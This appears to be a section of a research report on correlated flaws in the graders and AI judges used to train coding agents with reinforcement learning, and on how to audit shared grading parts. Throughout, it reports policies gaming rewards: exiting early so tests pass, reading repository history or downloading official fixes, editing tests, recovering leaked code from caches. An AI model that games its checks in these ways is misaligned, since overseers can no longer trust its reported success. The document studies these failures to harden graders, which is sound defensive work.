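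Take an invented mix of 100 environments in four groups of 25, where each group has its own harness. The correlation is 0.4 between environments with the same harness and 0.05 between the rest. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 1,200 share a harness and 3,750 don't, so the mean correlation is

(1,200 × 0.4 + 3,750 × 0.05) / 4,950 ≈ 0.135,

and the effective number of environments is

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.135) ≈ 7.

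If the exploit rate in a single environment typically varies by 10 points between runs, the average over the mix varies by about 3.8 points. With 100 independent environments, the average would vary by only 1 point.

Adding more environments to the same four harnesses barely helps, since even a thousand would have an effective number of only 7.2. Spreading the original hundred over twenty harnesses would raise the effective number to 13.6. Giving each environment its own harness would raise it to 16.8, where the remaining correlation of 0.05 between environments limits it.

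Environments also differ in how much they contribute to training. Let w_i be environment i's share of the total reward, so that the shares add up to 1, and let r_ij be the correlation between environments i and j, with r_ii = 1. Then

n_eff = 1 / Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j r_ij.

With equal shares, this gives the same result as before. If one harness group earns 70% of the reward and the other three earn 10% each, the effective number falls from 7 to about 4. Reward is an imperfect weight because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer gets the same score, so an easy environment can supply plenty of reward but hardly affect the policy. Each environment's share of the total advantage magnitude would be a better weight where developers record it.

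The formula assumes that errors vary equally in every environment, although a strict grader's exploit rate may barely change while a lenient one's varies widely. Unequal correlations don't distort the variance of an average, but the average correlation can hide a group of environments whose errors are strongly correlated. In the invented mix, the 25 environments of one harness group are equivalent to only 2.4 independent ones.

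Correlation can also understate a shared flaw when one grader is more lenient than the other. Two of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment mishandled points on a straight line in the same way. This flaw caused one program to fail 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The correlation between those failures is only 0.40, even though the overlap was as large as those counts allowed.

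The most serious limitation is that a mean correlation describes typical variation, not the worst case. Suppose the average exploit rate is 10% in each of two mixes. In the first mix, every environment is exploited in one run out of a hundred, and about 9% are exploited in the other runs. In the second, about 19% are exploited in half the runs and 1% in the rest. The pairwise correlation is about 0.09 in both, but only the first mix ever has a run in which every environment is exploited. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) makes this point about groups of AI agents that approve changes to computer systems. Adding agents makes a group safer only if it reduces the chance that many of them approve the same invalid change.

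### Why voting cannot remove a shared weakness

Zhou gives a theoretical reason to expect judges to err together. Suppose each judge has no reference answer and responds to how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and q_i(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. Zhou assumes that q_i never falls as s rises, and that the judges decide independently once s is fixed.

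For two judges the proof takes a few lines. Draw two wrong answers at random, with plausibilities s and s′. Both judges are at least as likely to accept the more plausible one, so

(q₁(s) − q₁(s′)) × (q₂(s) − q₂(s′)) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out and averaging over all such draws gives

E[q₁(s) q₂(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)].

The left side is the rate at which both judges accept a wrong answer, and the right side is the rate we would expect if their errors were independent. The same step extends the result to a third judge if we treat q₁q₂ as a single judge's acceptance probability, since q₁q₂ also never decreases as s rises.

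The same inequality explains part of what Knight and Leveson found. If some inputs are harder than others, programs written in isolation will still fail together more often than you'd expect from their average failure rates. Shared failures therefore don't prove that two programs, or two graders, share a component.

Zhou's second result covers every monotone voting rule, meaning any rule, such as majority or unanimity, under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Under these rules, the panel's probability of accepting cannot fall as s rises. If each judge draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts when it is at most q_i(s), then raising s with the numbers fixed can switch judges only from rejecting to accepting. If the rule accepts whenever all the judges do, the panel's probability of accepting is also at least the product of all the q_i(s), which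 approaches 1 where every judge is nearly certain to accept.

Suppose three judges each accept 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of implausible ones, and half the wrong answers are plausible. Each judge accepts 50% overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers, but they actually accept 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, that figure rises to 73%, and a majority vote would accept 97%.

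The result assumes that the judges all rely on a single signal. A judge that checks something else, for example by running the code or solving the problem before looking at the answer, can reject an answer however plausible it is. Voting can also still help under the theorem, since a panel that must be unanimous to accept an answer never accepts more than its strictest member does.

In Zhou's re-scoring experiment, the panel did little better than its strictest judge, Llama, would have done alone. After training, judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. This 17% excess was close to the largest possible, because Llama accepted only about 598 wrong answers in total, and the other two judges both agreed on 97% of those. On programming problems, where the judges were stricter individually,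 three judges unanimously accepted 16.4% of wrong programs, 2.38 times the rate expected under independence.

Zhou also trained a policy against the unanimous verdict of a three-judge panel. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. A wrong answer earns reward from such a panel only if every member misses the error, so training selects for the errors that other judges are most likely to miss too.

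### Ordinary answers and optimised answers

The correlation between two graders' errors depends on the answers used to measure it, and training changes those answers. Suppose two graders each wrongly accept 5% of ordinary wrong answers, independently of each other, and both accept every early exit. If early exits make up 0.1% of the wrong answers, the correlation between the graders' errors is 0.02. If training raises that share to 50%, the correlation rises to 0.90, although neither grader has changed. At 100%, the correlation is undefined because both graders accept every wrong answer and their errors no longer vary.

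After training, all three judges in Zhou's data accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not unanimously accepted before. For 117 of these, no judge had accepted the answer before training, so an estimate made then would have counted them as cases where every judge was right.

The ratio of observed to expected unanimous errors can fall even as shared error grows. Before training, the three judges unanimously accepted 43.8% of wrong answers, 1.8 times the rate expected if they erred independently. After training, they unanimously accepted 55.2%, but this was only 1.2 times the expected rate, because each judge had become so lenient that chance alone would produce many unanimous acceptances. Someone who tracked only the ratio would conclude that the judges had become more independent.

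Error overlap measured on ordinary answers can also overstate how much error two graders will share after training. Judges may make many of the same errors on hard problems but have different exploitable flaws, and the policy needs only one flaw in the judge that trains it. The judges that scored immediately in Liu and colleagues' experiment were an example of this.

### Estimating the common share from transfer

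Transfer experiments avoid this problem because they measure errors after a policy has optimised against a grader. Let D be the rise in rewarded exploits in the source environment, compared with a control trained on a sound reward. Let T_s be the average transfer effect in targets that share the relevant grading part, and T_i the average in the same targets with an independent grader. The rise in the source then divides into three shares:

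- (T_s − T_i) / D, which carries over through the shared part
- T_i / D, which carries over without it
- (D − T_s) / D, which stays in the source

Suppose the rise is 50 points in the source, 30 in targets with the shared part and 5 in the others. The shared part then accounts for 50% of the source's rise, 10% also appears in targets without that part, and the remaining 40% is specific to the source. The 50% is a kind of beta-factor for errors that a policy has learnt to cause. The 10% may reflect a greater readiness to cheat, but it could also come from a shared part that nobody has identified. As in the four-cell design, the independent graders' flaws need to be about as easy to find as the shared part's, or T_i will be too low.

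These averages conceal how much the result depends on the particular environments, grading parts and training runs in the experiment. A variance model can separate them. Let y be the transfer effect in a target environment e with grading part p after training run s, and write

y = μ + R_s + P_sp + V_e + ε.

Here μ is the overall mean. R_s is high when the policy from run s cheats more in every environment. P_sp is high when that policy has found a flaw in part p, which raises the exploit rate in all environments with that part. V_e is high when environment e is easy to exploit in every run, and ε is the residual.

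Across runs, the correlation between two environments with the same part is

(Var R + Var P) / (Var R + Var P + Var ε),

and between two environments with different parts it is

Var R / (Var R + Var P + Var ε).

V_e drops out because it stays the same from run to run. If the variances of R, P and ε are 5, 35 and 60, the two correlations are 0.40 and 0.05, and the effective number for the invented mix is again 7. Separating R from P also helps in choosing a repair, because replacing the shared harness can reduce P but not R, which belongs to the policy.

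To estimate the variances, the researcher has to attach every version of the part to every set of tasks, and the source environment should use each version in turn. Four harnesses, ten sets of tasks and eight training runs, two with each harness as the source, would give 320 measurements. In a real mix, the policy trains on all the harnesses at once and may find several flaws or none, so this experiment gives only a first estimate of the variance of P for the mix.

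The 320 measurements contain only eight independent observations of R. Even with no measurement error and normally distributed effects, a 95% interval for the variance of R would run from 0.4 to 4.1 times the estimate. Twenty runs would narrow that to between 0.6 and 2.1 times. Adding environments to each run helps separate P from ε but can't make up for too few runs.

The researcher should fit the model twice, once to rewarded exploits and once to attempts. If P is large for both, the policy has probably learnt to recognise the part, and it would still attempt the exploit in a harness that looks the same but behaves differently.

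## Auditing a training mix for shared grading parts

The variance model in the previous section needs many training runs. An audit of the graders takes less compute, and developers can start it before training. It can show which environments share a part, what flaws that part has and where a known exploit would earn reward, but not whether a policy would learn the exploit.

No published audit appears to cover all six steps below. The procedure combines methods from separate research groups with the comparison between shared and independent graders.

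1. List every grading part of every environment, such as the harness, sandbox image, task template, test generator, judge model, judge prompt and answer extractor. Include anything the policy can reach while it works, such as old files, repository history and the network.
2. Build a table with a row for each environment and a column for each part.
3. Weight each part by the share of the mix's reward that passes through it, or by the share of the total advantage magnitude where developers record it.
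4. Test each part once for false positives, starting with the parts that carry the most weight.
5. Replay every confirmed exploit in all the environments that use the part, and in a random sample of those that don't.
6. Repair one part, continue training from the same checkpoint with the old and the repaired version, and compare exploit rates in every environment.

The table from step 2 also shows which environments to compare when estimating the effective number of graders. The sample in step 5 has to be fairly large because, even if an exploit fails in all 20 environments drawn at random from a big mix, up to 14% of the environments that don't use the shared part could still accept it, at 95% confidence.

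### A mix of six environments

In this invented mix, the developers know of four parts that more than one environment uses.

| Environment | Share of reward | Harness | Repository template | Judge | Answer extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python bug fixes | 30% | Yes | Yes | | |
| Go bug fixes | 20% | Yes | Yes | | |
| Programming puzzles | 15% | Yes | | | |
| Data scripts | 10% | | | | |
| Factual questions | 15% | | | Yes | Yes |
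| Maths problems | 10% | | | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward through the part** | | 65% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The bottom row adds up to more than 100% because the same reward can pass through several parts. The auditor tests the harness first because the largest share of the reward passes through it. The judge and the answer extractor always occur together, so the auditor can't tell which of them caused an error by comparing environments. To find out, the auditor would have to replace one and keep the other.

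If the harness accepts the early exit, the auditor replays the exploit in the four environments where the policy submits a program, including the data scripts, which have their own harness. Training then continues in two branches, one with the old harness and one with a repaired version.

| Environment | Early exit accepted | Rewarded exploits, old harness | Rewarded exploits, repaired harness |
|---|---|---|---|
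| Python bug fixes | 95% | 20% | 14% |
| Go bug fixes | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Programming puzzles | 95% | 18% | 1% |
| Data scripts | 90% | 12% | 12% |
| Factual questions | Not applicable | 4% | 4% |
| Maths problems | Not applicable | 1% | 1% |

The Go environment uses the shared harness but rejects the early-exit exploit, because its developers added a check that every test has reported. The data scripts accept the exploit, and their harness turns out to be an old copy of the shared one under a new name. The exploit therefore works in environments that supply 55% of the reward. The estimate from the inventory was 65%, and it wrongly included Go and left out the data scripts.

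The repair stops nearly all the cheating on the puzzles. On the Python bug fixes, the rate falls by only 6 points because the policy switches to reading the official fix in the repository's history, which is a flaw in the template. The data scripts don't improve because the repair wasn't applied to their copy. An auditor who looked only at the average over the six environments would see a fall from 10.7% to 6.8% and miss these differences between environments. The branch with the old harness is needed because exploit rates can also change for other reasons as training continues.

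### Flaws that recur in real environments

While training Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes into the repositories of 114 environments. Every one to three days they extracted records from 10,000 to 100,000 sessions and searched them for warning signs, such as an agent reading the grader's files. They also rebuilt the three highest-scoring submissions in each environment to see what the programs did. The table gives their counts of reward hacks by mechanism.

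| Mechanism | Environments with at least one fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback, attached data or errors reveal the reference | 60 |
| A constant or trivial answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| The submission hands the work to an existing program | 15 |
| The policy can recover the solution from files, history or the network | 14 |
| The reward favours the wrong behaviour, such as extra tool calls | 11 |
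| The submission contains a table of expected outputs | 2 |

As with the sixty leaks discussed earlier, flaws that work the same way don't necessarily come from a shared part. The counts also leave out fixes to the development kit, the sandbox platform and the agents' harness, which many environments share. The table therefore can't show how many of the flaws had a common cause. Developers could find out by recording which file each fix changed and which environments import that file.

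Repository history is a clearer case because many coding environments handle it the same way. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, a system for training coding agents, reported that before they added defences, the incidence of agents reading the history was 4.6% to 20.5%, and that of agents editing test files was 2.4% to 19.4%. They built the defences into the sandbox, so every task benefits. The sandbox reduces the history to a single commit while the agent works, restores it for grading, and reverts any edits to the tests.

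Leaked solutions can also be found outside the history. The training environment CodeWorld and the benchmark FeatureBench both involve adding features to software. In *Maco-RL*, models working on them recovered the target code from build folders, package archives and caches, which removing the history would not have prevented.

CodeWorld's developers adapted FeatureBench's method of constructing tasks, so the leak may have come with it. A policy that learnt during training to look for leftover code could then have scored better on the benchmark by doing the same there. An inventory should therefore include the benchmarks that developers use to measure progress, as well as the training environments.

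CodeWorld also shows why the weights in step 3 should be based on reward. In one early training run, models recovered leaked code in 12.33% of all attempts at CodeWorld tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. Weights based on all attempts would have badly understated how much of the reward came through the leak.

### Testing a part once

When many tasks come from one template, testing one of them may be enough. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) looked for grader flaws by introducing one deliberate mistake into a correct run and checking whether the grader still accepted it. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena consists of office tasks in a browser. Across both, tasks built from the same template received the same verdict in 107 of 109 comparisons.

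In one AppWorld template, an agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The template's tests never count the new requests, so they accept a run that sends one of them twice. Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks from 16 templates. In 11 templates, the repeat caused no additional write. In the other five, the tests caught the duplicate in three templates and missed it in two, where they missed it in all three tasks from each template. Adding one count per template made the tests reject all six duplicates while still accepting all six correct runs.

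In WorkArena, the flaw was in a script that records when an agent fills in a form field outside its task. The record is usually lost when the agent submits the form and a new page loads. When the grader ran once, after submission, it accepted all 36 runs with an unwanted entry. A version that stored the record outside the page rejected 12 such runs and accepted 12 correct ones.

Abrich trained no policy, and these flaws might not grow in training. A run with a duplicate payment request earns the same reward as a correct run, so the reward doesn't push the policy towards duplicates or away from them. Agents repeated the call without prompting in 29 of the 249 published baseline runs that created a payment request, although none of those 29 runs passed.

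Testing trivial submissions takes less work and doesn't require a correct run to start from. In one Avalon-M1 environment, where the task was to build an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, printing "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score. Zarov and colleagues noticed this because 53 of 225 sessions ended on the same score. They recommend confirming that empty, constant and do-nothing submissions score about zero. Random answers should be tested too. One cryptography grader gave a constant verdict zero, but a simulated program that guessed at random would have scored about 12,200, eight times the score of a partial reference implementation.

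A stronger test is to ask a capable model to cheat. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, did this with three frontier models on 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. The models couldn't read the graders' code but found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. An AI judge separated exploits from honest solutions, and people who checked the first 49 exploited tasks found no errors. Because the models were asked to cheat, 22% is probably higher than the share of tasks a policy would exploit unprompted.

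The count of exploitable tasks is also uncertain. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reports the same number of successful exploits, 3,632, but in 323 of 1,968 tasks. The two papers' counts match on one benchmark and differ only on a family of benchmarks that share some tasks, probably because the teams merged the duplicates differently. An audit of a training mix can run into the same problem, so each task needs an identifier that stays the same when someone copies the task into another environment.

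### Repairing a part and watching the others

Zeng and colleagues applied the same repair to whole collections of tasks. They moved each grader into a sandbox that the agent couldn't change and copied over only the agent's output files. Then, in up to 15 rounds, one language model searched each task for remaining exploits and another repaired them. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded when told to cheat on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench.

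| State of the graders | No help | Given documented exploits | Given the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Also repaired task by task | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The common repair cut the success of documented exploits by 77 points, so most of them must have depended on the agent's access to the grader's workspace. The repair did little to stop an attacker that had read the grader's code, because the attacker could still tamper with the copied files or exploit weak checks in a particular task.

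The common repair had a larger effect on the collection whose tasks share more of their grading. Without help, Opus 5's success rate fell from 93.1% to 3.1% on KernelBench, where the agent has to write fast programs for graphics processors, but only from 90.1% to 62.8% on SETA, a varied collection of automatically generated tasks. Zhong and colleagues explain that KernelBench tasks all use the same harness, so an agent that overwrites the harness's timer can fake an enormous speed-up on any of them. Sharing may not account for the whole difference, because the KernelBench repair also moved the timing into a separate process.

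Repairs can also spread through a shared part. Zhong and colleagues let the models repairing KernelBench graders exchange fixes to the common harness. The final grader for one task contained code from the repairs of 13 other tasks but none from its own repair.

Blocking one exploit can lead a policy to use another, as in the invented mix. After Zarov and colleagues removed the official fixes from the repository history in OpenSWE, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. An auditor who counted only reads of the history would have concluded that the repair had worked. The network was the next shared part to fix, and it needed rules for individual sites and pages because many tasks have to download packages.

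A repair can also reject honest work. In the Terminal Bench experiment, Opus 5 succeeded in 91.2% of its honest attempts after all the repairs, but in 71.2% when Zeng and colleagues left out the checks that protect correct solutions. If forty environments shared the repaired part, the same mistake would withhold deserved reward in all forty. The auditor should therefore replay known correct solutions along with the exploits.

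### When language models run the audit

Developers can hand most of these steps to language models, but the models make mistakes that are easy to miss. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The patches were meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. The paper's first version, from June, reported that 14 tasks (28.6%) accepted such a patch.

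For later versions, Rajan compared each accepted patch with the official fix, partly by running both on the same inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only accepted patches were the official fix or an equivalent, so the supposed exploits were correct answers. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4%. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, since it averaged 57.8% over three runs with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker.

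The repairs were even less reliable. A model wrote new tests to block the exploits, and an AI judge decided whether each test would work. In the first run where Rajan tried the new tests on the official fix, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected it. Across all runs, executing the tests could confirm or refute 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked its exploit, and 30 of those verdicts were wrong. In one run, the judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

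Two bugs in the audit's own code also went unnoticed for a time. One paired the new tests with the wrong exploits, and the other applied only part of a patch and ran the tests anyway. Models from a single family wrote and judged both the attacks and the tests, so their mistakes could have a common cause, just as graders' mistakes can. Running the code is a much better check than asking another model from that family.

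Rajan also examined training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The model was trained on 5,016 recorded attempts, each of which had passed its task's tests. Of the 873 attempts that Rajan compared with the correct fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case that the task described. A model that reviewed those differences judged 6.9% of all 873 to be wrong fixes. No person labelled them, and a second model's review would put the figure higher. The figure is still far below the share of tasks that an attacker can exploit on purpose, but that share was measured on different tasks.

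### Flaws that training did not amplify

Zhang trained one copy of a small coding model on the original tests and another on a much larger extra set. The experiment also tested whether an audit's findings predict what training does. The problems were short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, and each arm had five seeds and ran for 400 steps.

Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs for each problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. A problem's leakiness is

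leakiness = (programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones) / (programs that pass the original tests).

If 10 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4. This audit measures how often the tests accept the policy's ordinary mistakes, and it requires no training or search for exploits.

The audit predicted very well which problems would produce false rewards. During training on the original tests, Zhang measured what share of each problem's rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Across 216 problems, the rank correlation between this share and leakiness was 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 problems the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests of 18 problems would have removed about half the false rewards.

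Those false rewards had little effect on what the model learned. They made up 14.5% of all rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Zhang scored both copies on held-out problems with the extra tests, and the copy trained on those tests scored 0.20 points higher. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had fixed in advance. The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training, so the weak tests made it look better than it was but did little or no harm to its ability.

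GRPO helps explain why, because it gives all the passing programs in a group the same advantage. A mistake therefore has an edge only when every passing program is wrong. That happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, and the share didn't grow. Zhang also looked at 11 wrong outputs that kept earning reward. Among programs that only the original tests accepted, the untrained models produced 9 of these outputs at least as often as the trained ones.

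An audit of this kind measures exposure to a flaw, which is not evidence that the policy has learnt to exploit it. A hundred environments with the same weak grading part can give many false rewards for mistakes the policy was already making. Showing that the policy has learnt to exploit the part still requires the control with a sound reward.

The result comes only from short problems and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two other small models gave similar correlations, 0.81 and 0.70, and again showed no growth in false rewards, even in new runs of 800 steps. But for one of the two, the 800-step runs would probably have missed a rise of four points. With five seeds, the main experiment couldn't reliably detect a true gap in ability between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

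The flaws in the MBPP tests were also mostly unrelated to each other. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests normally fails the next problem's, so the policy had no single trick to learn. This matches the condition in *Wrong the Same Way* where each problem accepted its own wrong answer and the share of wrong rewarded answers shrank. Zhang's result is therefore weaker evidence about portable exploits such as the early exit. The 27-billion-parameter models in *Maco-RL* could search for leftover code in one task after another, so we can't safely assume that use of that exploit would stay flat too.

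### Links that an inventory misses

Graders can fail for a shared reason that doesn't appear in any list of files. If one person or model writes the tests for several environments, the tests may leave out the same cases even though they share no code. Students working separately in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same mistakes, so a single author would probably repeat mistakes at least as often.

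The policy can have the same blind spots as the test author. Zhang found that the leakiness of individual problems correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between three unrelated model families, so the weak tests let through mistakes that different models tend to make. A model that writes tests may fail to anticipate them too. Nobody appears to have measured how much a common author raises the correlation between graders' errors. An experiment could have several authors each write tests for the same sets of tasks, then compare error correlations within and between authors.

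Judges can also have a common origin, like the small judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which were trained on a larger model's written reasoning. Developers often don't know what a commercial judge was trained on. They can record the known sources in the inventory, but they can only find out whether judges share a weakness by testing them on answers that a policy has optimised.

Copied code is easier to find. A search for identical files misses a harness that someone has renamed or lightly edited, but removing comments, spacing and variable names before the comparison will catch many such copies. One of the agents that Zarov and colleagues trained used nearly the same method to recognise disguised test programs. The comparison would still miss a thorough rewrite or a paraphrased copy of a flawed judge prompt. Replaying exploits outside the listed part can reveal both, because it tests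 how the grader behaves rather than what its code looks like.

A shared cause can also lie in the policy itself. In an Avalon-M1 environment about betting on past cricket matches, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, while a well-calibrated market implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having memorized results from its original training data. Any environment built on past events could have the same problem, even if its grader shares nothing with other graders. In a catastrophe insurance simulator, Zarov and colleagues altered the historical storms so that a model could no longer identify the season.
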